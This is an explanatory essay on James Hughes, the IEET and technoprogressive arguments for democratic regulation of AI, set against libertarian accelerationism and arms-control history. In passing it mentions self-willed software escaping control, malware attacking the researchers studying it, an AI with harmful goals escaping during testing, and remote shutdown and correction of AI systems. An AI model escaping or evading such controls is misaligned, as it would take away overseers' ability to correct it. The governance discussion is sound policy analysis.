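# James Hughes, the IEET and the technoprogressive case for democratic control of AI

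## Who are the technoprogressives, and what did Citizen Cyborg argue?

Transhumanists believe that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits of health, lifespan and ability. They look forward to sharper memories and steadier moods as well as longer lives, and some hope to move minds into computers. They have never agreed on politics. Technoprogressives, many of them transhumanists, belong to the democratic left. They hold that human emancipation needs both technological progress and democracy, and they want governments to regulate technology and share out its benefits. The American sociologist James Hughes set out this position in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), and that year he co-founded the technoprogressives' main think tank, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

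Hughes first called the position "democratic transhumanism". He told Marc Roux, a French transhumanist who interviewed him, that by 2009 its supporters had adopted the word "technoprogressive", which he thought was more elegant. He said that by democracy they mean strong guarantees of civil liberties and minority rights, a fairly equal distribution of wealth and power, and a strong state. By that standard, a country with free elections would fall short if a handful of very rich people owned its technology.

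### A movement divided over the state

The quarrel behind *Citizen Cyborg* is older than the book. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) traces it to Max More, a British philosophy student who had moved to California. More and a fellow student, T. O. Morrow, launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. ("Extropy" was their term for the opposite of entropy.) One of More's founding principles was "spontaneous order", the belief, taken from Friedrich Hayek and Ayn Rand, that free markets organize a society better than a state can. In a poll of the extropians' email list in early 2002, 56% of respondents described themselves as libertarians or anarchists. The poll counted only members who chose to answer, but the libertarian journalist Ronald Bailey likewise writes in *Trans-Human Expressway*, his review of *Citizen Cyborg* for Reason, that libertarian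 techno-optimists were the chief promoters of transhumanism in the late twentieth century. More had already softened his position in 2000, when he replaced spontaneous order with an "open society" under the rule of law.

In 1997 the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom organized a rival body, the World Transhumanist Association, that was open to other politics. Its founding declaration endorsed no party, but the drafters warned that advanced technology might extinguish intelligent life. They wanted a social order able to carry out responsible decisions, which already implied some role for government. They went further in an accompanying FAQ, where they wrote that if enhancement widened inequality beyond what a society would accept, that society would do better to tax and redistribute than to ban the technology.

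Hughes met Bostrom at the conference where he presented the first draft of his essay, and he soon helped reorganize the association and became its secretary. According to a note in the essay's fuller version, *The Politics of Transhumanism*, some extropians suspected him of turning the association into a vehicle for the left. He was its executive director from 2004 to 2006.

### Hughes and the IEET

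Hughes earned his doctorate in sociology at the University of Chicago, where he also worked at a center for clinical medical ethics. He was teaching health policy at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut, when *Citizen Cyborg* came out, and later moved to the University of Massachusetts Boston. He also wrote a column for the webzine Betterhumans and produced a weekly radio talk show. His proposals reflect his background in health policy, as he tends to think of an enhancement as a new medicine that a regulator should test and a public insurer should then pay for.

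Hughes and Bostrom founded the IEET in 2004 as a US nonprofit. Bostrom became a leading writer on the risks of superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every domain. Hughes stayed and still directs the institute. IEET's *2024 Progress Report & 2025 Plans* (2024) describes the institute's mission as spreading the idea that new technology can make the citizens of democracies freer and happier if it is safe and fairly distributed.

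The institute is small. It reports fifteen fellows, who mostly produce articles, book chapters and opinion pieces, and about ten interns over the years. It publishes a peer-reviewed journal, the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, and with university partners in Boston and Turin it has paid for postdoctoral researchers on the future of work, human enhancement, and AI and cognition. The money comes largely from one bequest, the Otten Trust, which can be used only for work on the ethics and policy of AI and human enhancement. By June 2024 the institute had received more than half of an expected million dollars. These figures come from the institute itself and measure its activity, not its influence on legislation.

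### The argument of the book

*Citizen Cyborg* (Hughes 2004) argues against Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama on one side and uncritical enthusiasts for enhancement on the other. Kass chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics. Fukuyama, a political theorist whom Kass appointed to the council, had written a book against genetic engineering. Glenn (2005) recalls in *Review of Citizen Cyborg* that Fukuyama also called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea. The roboticist Hans Moravec can serve as the extreme example of an enthusiast. When a critic asked him what would happen to ordinary people once robots surpassed them, Moravec answered that it hardly mattered, since they would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

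Hughes developed his case in essays before *Citizen Cyborg*. *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) starts from the claim that people are generally happier when they have rational control over the natural and social forces that shape their lives. Technology gives them control over nature and democracy gives them control over society, so someone who accepts this reasoning has no ground for wanting only one of the two.

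The first right to follow is control over one's own body and mind. Hughes calls the freedom to change one's body, including its abilities and its sex, "morphological freedom". The matching freedom for the mind is "cognitive liberty", which *Humanist transhumanism* (2005), Boing Boing's friendly review of the book, describes as the freedom to choose one's state of mind. Hughes applies this principle to drug law, arguing that a state that forbids cannabis is more likely to forbid the coming drugs for intelligence and mood, and that people made ill by drug use need a health service, not a prison. On the same principle, he counts transsexuals, campaigners for reproductive rights, and gay and lesbian couples who want children as political allies.

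The principle of bodily freedom is harder to apply to children. In a hostile review, Betterhumans' *Book Review Citizen Cyborg by James Hughes* (2005), the lawyer Wesley J. Smith objected that parents who choose a child's genes are exercising control over somebody else. He also quoted a passage in which Hughes says that parents have an obligation to create enhanced children once the enhancements are safe and available. Smith's objection has some force, because a right over one's own body does not extend to another person's, and a duty to enhance is hard to reconcile with a right to choose. Hughes also argues from equality that every child should have capacities equal to those of other children. But that argument cannot rely on bodily freedom, and it tends to favor public policy over private choice.

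Hughes's main objection to the enthusiasts is also about equality. He argues that if enhancements are available only to those who can buy them, the wealthy will have healthier, stronger, cleverer and longer-lived children, and class divisions will become biological. His remedy is to cover genetic and other enhancements under national health insurance. He takes as a model Warren Wagar's *A Short History of the Future* (1989), an imagined history in which a world government evaluates each enhancement and introduces it at a pace that lets most of humanity advance together. Under such a scheme, people who could have paid for early access lose the liberty to do so. Hughes accepts drawbacks of this kind, and grants that democratic regulation slows innovation in the short term. He expects it to help innovation in the long term, because people who trust that a technology is safe and available to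 them will not try to ban it.

Much of Hughes's case for the state depends on this last step, from public fear to public regulation. He supports it with two analogies. Trade unions resist automation less when workers can count on retraining and a safety net, and citizens object less to a power plant when an agency inspects it. Both are plausible, but we can't infer from them how voters would react to something as unfamiliar as an engineered child. Smith, in Betterhumans, thought the whole program ludicrous because it would have a future world government pay for everyone's redesign when millions of children were dying of malnutrition, measles and malaria. This is a strong objection to the program's priorities but a weaker one to the principle of universal access, because a government that cannot yet afford it may still have reason to aim for it.

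The book ends with a policy agenda that follows from these steps. The jacket of *Citizen Cyborg* lists broader and deeper human rights, reform of the law on genetic patents, health care for everyone and a basic guaranteed income. Hughes proposed the income partly because he already expected AI and nanotechnology to make human work increasingly unnecessary. In the 2002 essay he also proposed job retraining and a shorter working week.

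### Persons, apes and machines

One view in American bioethics at the time was that human rights belong to members of the human species. The bioethicists George Annas and Lori Andrews wanted a treaty that would make heritable changes to the human genome a "crime against humanity", because they thought a new species would undermine the foundation of those rights. In *Humanism for personhood*, Hughes (2004) calls this view "human-racism". He argues that rights belong to persons, regardless of their genes, sex or race. Following John Locke, he defines a person as an intelligent being that can reason, reflect and recognize itself as the same thinker from one time and place to another.

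A woman with an edited genome and an implant that improves her memory can still reason, reflect and know herself as the one who was there yesterday, so Hughes would count her as a person with every right she had before. On the species view, her standing could become doubtful if the changes went far enough, but Hughes recognizes no such limit. In *Beyond The Human Race*, he calls "humanness" an imagined community and mentions vaccinations, pacemakers and artificial limbs among the ways people already modify their bodies. Her better memory doesn't earn her extra rights either. Hughes wants political equality between the enhanced and everyone else, which only makes sense if personhood is a threshold with no higher grades above it.

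A chimpanzee is a harder case. It plainly thinks, but how far it can consider itself the same being over time is a question for animal research. Hughes takes seriously great apes' claim to "some rough moral parity" with humans because of their cognitive complexity, and he sides with the Great Ape Project, a campaign to extend human-level protections to them. On his view, a chimpanzee should therefore have something close to a person's protection from killing and captivity, whether or not it counts as a citizen. According to Smith, the book also proposes genetically enhancing animals so that they can speak.

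A self-aware machine counts as a person under Locke's definition, which doesn't require a biological body. Hughes explicitly says that rights and citizenship should extend to all persons, "ape, human, posthuman, or machine". But it is hard to establish that a machine is self-aware. We credit other people with self-awareness partly because they are built as we are. A machine might fluently describe itself as the same thinking thing from day to day yet have no inner life, and Locke's definition includes no way to tell the difference. A mistake in either direction would be serious, because a person might be treated as property or a mere tool might get a vote. Most AI systems would presumably not qualify as persons, and a democratic government would keep the same powers over them as it has over any other product.

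The test also excludes some humans. Hughes accepts this for fetuses and the brain-dead, whom he describes as lives without interests. Smith reports that the book uses the categories "property" and "sentient property" for human beings below the threshold, and he adds that these "presumably" include infants. He argues that if self-awareness decides who counts, human rights are no longer universal, and moral worth depends on whoever has the power to draw the line. This is the most serious objection to the book's ethics, because a rule that admits apes for their mental capacities cannot easily admit humans who have fewer of them, unless species also matters.

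The IEET has since used a looser standard. Its 2024 report favors definitions of personhood that include "all sentient beings", whether or not they are human in origin. Sentience, the capacity to feel, is far more common than self-awareness. Newborn babies and mice both have it, so Smith's objection is easier to answer under this standard, but deciding who should be a citizen is much harder.

In his early essays, Hughes also lists AI with nanotechnology and genetic engineering as a possible source of catastrophe, through war, terrorism or accident, and names it as a cause of mass unemployment. To help citizens govern themselves, he looks to human enhancement. In 2002 he expected that all humans would soon be guaranteed enough intelligence to take an active part in politics. He was cautious in the subtitle of *Engineering Better Citizens* (Hughes, 2004), where he wrote that enhancement does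 not guarantee better democracy, but better democracy may require it. Software has a clearer role in helping citizens in his later program. In *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, written after the November 2024 American election, he calls for digital tools for organizing, deliberating and voting that would reduce the time and mental effort politics demands.

### The Technoprogressive Declaration

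Ten years after the book, technoprogressives had a common statement of their position. Hughes drafted the Technoprogressive Declaration at the Transvision conference in Paris in November 2014, with members of the French transhumanist association, Amon Twyman of the Institute for Social Futurism and David Wood of the London Futurists. IEET's *What is Technoprogressivism* (2015) reprints it with the names of seven organizations and more than fifty people. The list includes Natasha Vita-More, who had founded the extropians' political action committee, but not Bostrom.

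The drafters' core commitment is that humanity needs both technological progress and democracy to free itself from its constraints. They state that AI, robotics and other technologies are destroying more jobs than they create, and conclude that every human being should have a guaranteed income, health care and lifelong access to education. They speak of freeing all persons from the necessity of toil, whereas many on the left would have asked for full employment. They reduce the old argument about personhood to one sentence, in which they promise to work for the expansion of rights to "all persons, human or not" but give no test for deciding who those persons are.

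The drafters devote two sentences to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects. They say technoprogressives should join the movements working to reduce it, teach those movements about emerging threats they do not yet take seriously, and propose ways new technologies could help. They look to "transnational cooperation" as the means, but name no agency, treaty or power of inspection.

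## How would they regulate dangerous AI?

The Technoprogressive Declaration called for nations to cooperate against catastrophe but did not say who would enforce the rules. Seven years earlier, Hughes had proposed international agencies that could inspect laboratories and monitor computer networks, backed by sanctions and, as a last resort, military force. He also suggested that governments license powerful AI systems and perhaps keep the most powerful ones for themselves.

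### Joy's proposal and Hughes's reply

Hughes developed this position in reply to Bill Joy, co-founder and chief technologist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In April 2000 Joy published an essay in Wired magazine about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and intelligent robots. He feared that the products of all three, unlike guns, might copy themselves. An engineered virus makes more viruses, and Joy thought future robots could multiply too. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that humanity should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them.

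Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, agrees with Joy that the danger is real. His best evidence is a mousepox virus that killed every mouse, which Australian researchers accidentally created while trying to make a viral contraceptive. He calls the threat from robots the most speculative of the three. He thought a self-willed intelligence might emerge spontaneously from the complexity of the Internet, an idea that now looks dated. But he argues that even a slight chance of so large a catastrophe deserves a serious response.

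Hughes rejects relinquishment mainly because these technologies are "dual-use", with peaceful as well as destructive applications. After the Second World War, many scientists wanted all nations to renounce nuclear weapons, but too few governments supported them. Nuclear power made this harder because the industry that supplies electricity also produces material for bombs. He expects governments to be just as unwilling to give up AI that might cure diseases or make industry cleaner.

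A ban would also stop research needed for defense. Scientists who are barred from working with anthrax or smallpox will struggle to develop vaccines against them, and a country that obeyed the ban would be vulnerable to countries that ignored it. Hughes thinks the same is true of robotics and nanotechnology.

His remaining reason is that giving up a technology leads to deaths. He mentions research on aging, new sources of energy, and protection from natural disasters such as pandemics and asteroid impacts. He suggests that renunciation might even be more dangerous over several decades. This is a reasonable argument against a permanent ban but a weaker one against a pause of a few years, which would delay the benefits without losing them.

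Instead of banning the technologies, governments might let scientists and companies regulate themselves. Hughes welcomes codes of ethics as a way to gain time, but he doesn't expect them to be enough. Companies protect their secrets, and few investors will pay to prevent a hypothetical apocalypse. In 2004 the US government offered billions of dollars for vaccines and treatments against biological weapons, but drug companies stayed away because they expected little profit from selling to government stockpiles. Hughes concludes that public agencies must do the checking, and that they must work internationally because the threats cross borders.

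### An inspectorate for technology

Under Hughes's proposed treaties, agencies would verify what happens in military and private laboratories, and states that cheated would face penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. He cites intellectual property as a precedent, since governments must already stop their firms from violating foreign patents and copyrights or risk international sanctions.

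Inspectors have less to look at with AI than with a nuclear program. Hughes thought the idea of a "facility" was irrelevant to AI research, so he proposed spreading the monitoring across the world's computer networks. Companies and public bodies already cooperate to find and stop computer viruses. Hughes wanted to link them with police and cyberwarfare agencies and have them watch for self-willed software as well.

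Hughes took other parts of the design from biosecurity. The Harvard biologist George Church had proposed that every machine for synthesizing DNA carry an electronic locator and block the synthesis of dangerous pathogens. Manufacturers would register the machines with an international authority and sell them only to approved laboratories. Hughes cites this proposal as a model and adds vetting for laboratory staff and official review of the most dangerous findings before publication. He also wants public money for safer designs and defensive technology, funded partly by a tax on the companies that profit from the risks.

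He admits that such surveillance would involve trade-offs between safety and freedom, but argues that open societies are easier to inspect. He thinks the main threats come from secret military programs and from groups hidden in closed regimes, while in a democracy trade unions and campaigners can raise the alarm when officials miss something. This is a good reason to want more democracies, but it doesn't explain how inspectors would gain access to dictatorships.

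### The record of arms control

Hughes draws his evidence from arms control, and much of it is discouraging. The United Nations created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, chiefly to keep nuclear power safe. After the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, the agency increasingly had to investigate whether states were using power stations as cover for weapons programs. It could not make Iraq, Iran or North Korea cooperate, and the UN could not muster enough economic or military pressure to force them. The United States and Russia also refused to accept anytime, anywhere inspections in their treaties of the early 1990s.

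Biological weapons are a worse case. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons program after signing it. In the 1990s governments began to negotiate spot checks of laboratories, but developing countries slowed the talks by insisting on help acquiring peaceful biotechnology. The talks failed in 2001, when the Bush administration pulled out to protect the secrets of biotechnology firms and American biodefense research. Hughes mistakenly writes that the United States withdrew from the convention, when it had left only the talks.

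Hughes concludes that complete prohibition has never been politically feasible, and that only agencies like the IAEA have made even slight progress. The Soviet Union cheated on a treaty when nobody could check its compliance, which supports his case for inspection. But the interests that defeated inspection in 2001 are at least as strong in AI, where companies and armed forces have just as much to hide.

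### Licenses, state ownership and bans

In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, Hughes (2007) applied this thinking to AI. He wanted governments and security firms to develop detectors and countermeasures for self-willed software, whether it evolved on its own, escaped by accident or was released on purpose. His example was the Storm Worm, a malicious program that had infected up to two million computers. When researchers tried to examine it, the infected machines flooded them with traffic to knock them offline. Hughes recognized that the police might need their own AI to catch such programs and might not be able to control it.

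He also urged people to enhance their own intelligence so they could compete with machine minds economically and in a conflict. He proposed a social wage to share the gains from automation.

The talk's most distinctive idea is that controls should become stricter as a system's capacities become more dangerous. Drivers need a license, so Hughes would also require one for an AI system as dangerous as a car. He would apply the rule to any mind, human or machine, that wants to exercise such a capacity. He suggested that if only governments should own nuclear weapons, then perhaps only governments should own superintelligences above a certain level. He added that we may need to talk about banning some technology. This is compatible with the chapter, where he objects to bans on whole fields of research, because a government can prohibit nerve gas without prohibiting chemistry.

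Suppose a regulator has to sort three AI systems under this scheme. The first books appointments for a clinic. It needs no license, because ordinary consumer law can deal with any mistakes it makes. The second finds security flaws in software and writes programs to exploit them. A bank could use it to test its defenses, but a thief could use it to rob the bank, so the regulator would license it to users who pass a check. The third can plan and carry out an attack on a national power grid without human help. Hughes would treat it like a bomb and reserve it for an accountable democratic government.

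The sorting is easy in this example only because we already know what each system can do. An engineer can estimate a car's danger from its weight and speed, and inspectors can detect a nuclear program by its uranium. Nobody can tell what an AI model can do by reading its code, and developers discover many of its abilities by testing the finished model. The three systems might even be one model with different tools and instructions. Testing after training would be too late for the most dangerous category, because a private company would already own something that only a state may own. The regulator would therefore have to predict the danger from the developer's plans. Underestimating it would leave a company with a weapon, while overestimating it would lead the state to take over a useful product.

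Hughes touches on this problem in his chapter's account of the first atomic test. The physicist Arthur Compton had suggested that losing the war would be better than accepting a chance of three in a million or more of igniting the atmosphere. Hughes asks whether that is the right limit and how anyone would know they had passed it, but he doesn't propose a limit of his own. The physicists could at least settle their question by calculation before the test, but AI developers have no theory that would let them do the same.

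Another problem with state ownership is that Hughes would entrust the most powerful AI to governments, even though he regards secret military programs as one of the main sources of danger. Requiring democratic accountability helps only where a government is accountable. Hughes took a milder position after the 2024 American election, when he called the European Union's AI rules a good start and asked for experiments with public ownership of the most powerful models, or with treating them as public utilities.

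### Can a regulator succeed where a ban would fail?

Hughes's argument that bans are unenforceable also counts against his own proposal. An agency enforcing his regulations would have to find hidden research and stop states that refuse to comply, just as it would if it were enforcing a ban. He concedes that any monitoring system can be deceived and that small laboratories are hard to find, and both problems remain when the research is legal under certain conditions.

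Regulation would require states to give up less than a ban would. A state that accepts inspection can still enjoy the technology's benefits, so it has less reason to cheat. Hughes has therefore shown that regulation would be easier to negotiate, but not that it would be easier to verify.

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, draws a different lesson from the same history. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argues against both bans on AI and a global AI regulator. He mainly criticizes Bostrom, who had discussed worldwide surveillance as a safeguard against catastrophic inventions, but most of these objections also apply to Hughes.

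Thierer notes that South Africa, Iraq and the Soviet Union ignored the biological weapons treaty, and that more than thirty countries refused to sign the land mine treaty. In 2023 the IAEA reported that about 2.5 tons of uranium it had been tracking in Libya were missing. He reasons that inspectors who can lose uranium are unlikely to keep track of computer code. Harmless and harmful AI also rest on much the same science, so an international AI agency would have to watch scientists constantly. Thierer fears that this would discourage useful research and lead to severe repression. He doubts that every country would admit such an agency, and points out that Russia and China can block action in the UN Security Council. He would instead rely on continuous dialogue, professional norms and informal agreements, while the United States keeps pace with its adversaries.

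The objection to surveillance is hard to answer if the regulator must monitor the entire Internet for self-willed software, as Hughes proposed. It has less force against inspections of a few large data centers, which would leave most researchers alone. Thierer's alternative also relies heavily on voluntary restraint, and a reckless developer can ignore a norm. One of his own figures is more encouraging for arms control. The number of nuclear weapons in the world fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000 today, although he says nobody can tell how much of the decline is due to treaties and how much to the cost of the weapons.

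Hughes and Thierer both assume that AI development is too dispersed for inspectors to check the way they check nuclear plants. David Wood, who helped draft the 2014 Declaration, disagrees. In *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI*, a 2025 post on his blog, dw2, he points out that the most advanced AI depends on large clusters of specialized chips, and that only a few companies provide certain services needed to make them. Governments could apply controls there and add independent auditors and tamperproof ways to shut systems down remotely. Small laboratories would be harder to police, but Wood thinks they are less likely to have the computing power to reach a breakthrough first.

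Wood would use these controls to enforce a global pause on AI that might lead to self-improving AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities). The pause would last until people could be highly confident that the result would be beneficial. His ballpark estimate of the chance that the world will pause is about two in three. One online critic put it at one in a hundred. If Wood is right about the chips, both Hughes's regulator and the kind of ban Hughes dismissed become more practical. Opponents of a pause would then have to base their case on the need for defensive research and the harm of delay.

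### The rules of 2026

No government has created the agency Hughes described, but the EU and the United States have both moved toward one, and the EU has come closest. According to the European Commission, its AI Office gained enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. The office can request information and access to a model for evaluation, require a company to reduce risks, ask it to withdraw a model from the market, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Its officials prefer to start with technical discussions and hold the formal powers in reserve. The Next Web reports that the rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based.

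This regulation applies across borders and carries substantial penalties, and it doesn't need a world government because companies want European customers. The Commission has much less leverage over a system that an army or a company elsewhere keeps for its own use. The Commission's AI Office may also have too few staff. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the organization Pour Demain judged the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate, and recommended that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

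On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models before their release. To measure danger in advance, the order requires three federal agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. These tests address only one kind of danger. Because the public cannot examine them, the unions, campaigners and independent experts Hughes relied on to keep regulators honest can do little with them.

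A lawyer writing for Just Security stresses that the order creates no mandatory license and that the administration could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, which is plausible because the administration has already blocked one frontier model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but calls this system arbitrary and suspects that the real motive was a feud with the model's developer, Anthropic, over safeguards on military uses of its AI. Whether or not that suspicion is right, a state with the powers Hughes proposes could use them against its opponents unless the law sets clear limits. Neither the European rules nor the American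 order reserves the most powerful systems for public ownership.

### Evidence of safety before building

Tests before release still allow a company to build a dangerous model. In *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance* (dw2, July 2026), Wood asks for evidence of safety earlier. He offers the commitments as a checklist for judging institutions and technologies, not as draft legislation. Wood says caution should increase with the scale, irreversibility and uncertainty of the possible harm. Where a failure could irreversibly harm civilization, he thinks developers should provide stronger evidence of safety than ordinary product testing supplies. For the most dangerous technologies, they should provide it at the design stage, because a pathogen or an AI with harmful goals might escape during the test.

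It is unclear what evidence a developer could offer at the design stage. AI developers cannot yet predict a model's behavior before building it as confidently as engineers can calculate the load a bridge can bear. A strict regulator might therefore approve no system in the most dangerous category, and Wood's commitment would then amount to the pause he called for in 2025.

Wood also wants human institutions to remain able to correct high-stakes AI systems and revoke the systems' authority. He says human control is not enough if the people in control are unaccountable, which is a useful corrective to Hughes's idea of state ownership. But he lists as an open question how institutions could gain enough leverage to stop the most powerful companies and states from opting out. Hughes faced the same problem in 2007 and could only hope for a global movement strong enough to overcome it.

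On September 19 and 20, 2026, Wood hosted *The Technoprogressive Opportunity*, a conference in London that his group, London Futurists, organized with the IEET. The IEET had invited people to help "chart a global technoprogressive policy agenda". The program included a talk on a future international AI agency, another by an activist from PauseAI UK, and a discussion with the audience about which policies to prioritize. The organizers' event page records 160 attendees but no joint declaration.

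## Why not leave AI to the market?

Hughes thinks elected governments should make the final decisions about powerful AI. Many of his fellow transhumanists and some of the technology industry's leading investors would rather let private developers build it as fast as they can, with little or no state control. This position, called libertarian acceleration, grew out of an older complaint that voters and officials cannot manage technology well and have no right to try.

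### Escaping from politics

Max More, co-founder of the Extropy Institute, gave the complaint a moderate form. In *Principles of Extropy* (2003), he argues that no group of experts can understand and control an economy full of people as complex as themselves. He wants people to improve institutions one at a time, by consent. They might even join a strict, hierarchical community if they could leave. In a 2004 essay that Hughes quotes in *Problems of Transhumanism* (2010), More wrote that democratic arrangements "have no intrinsic value". He hoped that people who transcended their biology could also improve on "monkey politics".

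The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was blunter, writing in *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), an essay for the online journal Cato Unbound, that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. After governments responded to the financial crisis with more debt and intervention, he concluded that free markets would never be popular enough to win elections. He blamed this partly on the growth of welfare since 1920 and partly on votes for women, though he later added that nobody should lose the vote. Because he thought he could not persuade voters, he wanted to get away from them through new communities on the internet, in outer space or on floating settlements at sea.

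He did not include AI among his escape routes, and it would be a poor one. Settlers on an ocean platform mostly leave other people alone, but a company that releases a powerful model affects workers who never bought it and hospitals that criminals may use it to attack. More would let people try any idea with the consent of those involved, but these workers and hospitals have not consented.

Hughes also disputes Thiel's idea of freedom. In his 2002 essay on democratic transhumanism, he follows the economist Amartya Sen in arguing that people need health care, education and less inequality to be free. Someone who can't afford a doctor gains little from the right to buy any treatment on the market. Doubts about democracy were fairly common among transhumanists. In surveys of the World Transhumanist Association in 2005 and 2007, a third of respondents would not affirm that multiparty democracy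 with civil liberties was the best existing system.

### The case for acceleration

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies, makes the economic case for leaving AI to the market in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He draws on Friedrich Hayek's idea that knowledge of what people want is scattered among buyers and sellers. Prices bring that knowledge together, and a central planner never has it. For AI, this means that thousands of companies trying out a model will find uses that no ministry would have thought of.

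Andreessen answers worries about inequality with an estimate from the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces. The rest goes to society, largely as better and cheaper products. On jobs, he appeals to David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still hires the secretary, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't operate. Andreessen likewise expects people to have work even when machines do everything better. He thinks a basic income would turn them into "zoo animals". Because AI could prevent deaths from disease and car crashes, he calls slowing it down "a form of murder".

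The argument about knowledge is the strongest of these, and Hughes has no good reply to it on how a clinic or a factory should use AI. The other arguments prove less. Nordhaus estimated how much society gains in total, not who gains. A translator who loses her income is poorer even if her phone now translates for free. Comparative advantage guarantees that people will have something to sell, but not that they can live on what they earn from it. The secretary keeps her job because the surgeon's hours are limited, but if a company can run another AI secretary for fifty cents an hour, no employer will pay a human much more than that for the same work. The charge of murder counts the lives AI might save but leaves out the deaths it might cause.

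Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, defends the market on grander grounds. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the pseudonymous Beff Jezos announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022. Two months later, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argued for it from physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. In their account, matter tends to organize itself to capture more energy. Life does this well, and intelligent life does it better. They call capitalism a form of intelligence too, because it moves resources to the organizations that use them best. They argue that regulators can steer it only with crude models and incomplete information, and that corruption at the top damages the whole system. In their view, regulators also suppress the variety that an adaptive system needs.

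From this the two writers conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed up the process. A reader objected beneath the essay that, by the same logic, a doctor might as well refuse to treat a cancer patient because her body would return useful nutrients to the ecosystem. The reader is right, because people can have good reasons to resist a future even if physics favors it. The writers add that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, so on their terms the process could succeed by replacing us. Andreessen, who lists Beff Jezos among his "patron saints", promises that the machine of markets and technology works for humans, but nothing in the physics supports that promise.

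### Bailey's case against majorities

Ronald Bailey makes a more careful argument, about the limits of democracy. In his review of *Citizen Cyborg* for Reason, he accused Hughes of "fetishizing democratic decision-making" and warned that a majority might ban the technologies Hughes hopes for. He said the European social democracies Hughes admired had already banned several. Some of his examples were wrong, since Britain had licensed embryo cloning for stem cell research in 2004, but Germany did have strict laws.

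Bailey developed the argument in Reason's 2009 paper *Transhumanism and the Limits of Democracy*. He borrows the philosopher John Rawls's principle that reasonable people disagree about ultimate questions and should not use the state to impose their answers. He says elected American legislators ignored this principle when they banned the mailing of contraceptives, outlawed marriage between blacks and whites in 38 states, and passed laws under which officials sterilized some 66,000 people.

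His most telling case is more recent. In 2002 Michelle and Jayson Whitaker asked Britain's fertility regulator to let them select an embryo whose tissue would match their sick son's. The regulator refused on ethical grounds, so the couple went to the United States to have the embryo selected. After their second son was born, doctors used stem cells from his umbilical cord to treat his brother. Six years later both boys were reportedly healthy.

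George Dvorsky, responding on the IEET's website, observed that by "democracy" Bailey meant any collective interference with civil liberties. Hughes, by contrast, counts strong minority rights as part of democracy. Darnovsky (2009), in *Libertarians Diss Democracy*, criticized Bailey from outside transhumanism and remarked that the minority he wanted to protect was transhumanists. That is fair about his motives, but the same rule would have protected the Whitakers, who were not transhumanists. Hughes replied in 2010 that neither companies nor states should lightly override people's control over their own bodies, and that technoprogressives could win majorities.

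So the two men are closer on bodily freedom than Bailey suggests. Bailey's argument is much weaker when applied to AI, because an employer's decision to replace a thousand clerks with software is not a private choice about the meaning of life. Rawls is also an awkward ally for a libertarian, since his theory of justice permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off.

### Hughes's program for AI

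Bailey also complained that Hughes wants to redistribute wealth without considering how people create it. Hughes pays more attention to production in *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*. The essay is undated, but it was probably written in early 2025, since it refers to an alliance between Elon Musk and Donald Trump. In it, Hughes wants progressives to build as well as to tax and redistribute more aggressively.

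Billions of people produced the writing used to train large language models, and Hughes thinks this labor entitles them to a say in how the models work and dividends from the profits. But dividends based on contribution would go to the wrong people, since a prolific blogger would get thousands of times more than a farmer who has never posted a word. A dividend for everyone makes more sense if we treat language and knowledge as a common inheritance. The claim to a say has a better basis, because people ordinarily expect some control over powers that affect their lives, whether or not they contributed any writing.

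Hughes would begin with a "small but growing" universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no means test or work requirement. Most progressive economists still aim for full employment, so he would combine the payment with retraining, help finding work, and public projects that create jobs. He would also strengthen labor rights to give workers more control over automation. He concedes that any such gains will speed up automation, presumably because employers have more reason to replace expensive workers, and that this will increase the need for a basic income. Unions may also be too weak to manage the change. In a 2024 interview with David Orban, Hughes noted that only 11% of American workers belong to a union, and that gig work and the decline of large factories make organizing harder.

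Hughes proposes antitrust action to break up monopolies, and experiments with public ownership or utility status for the most powerful models. A utility can stay in private hands, as many electricity companies do, while a regulator controls its prices and requires it to serve everyone. Antitrust officials try to restore competition, whereas a utility regulator accepts that a few suppliers will dominate. Hughes could use antitrust against media and internet platforms and utility regulation for models that are too expensive to duplicate, but he doesn't say how he would decide which remedy to apply.

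In a spring 2026 talk, summarized in the IEET's newsletter (IEET 2026), Hughes defended government by algorithm and also proposed universal basic compute. "Compute" is the processing power that runs AI. The Digital Speaker's *A Slice of AI* traces the idea to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who suggested giving everyone a share of a future model's computing resources instead of cash. According to MishTalk, Altman has since imagined giving every person a trillion tokens a year to sell or keep as wealth. Tokens are the small units of text that a language model processes.

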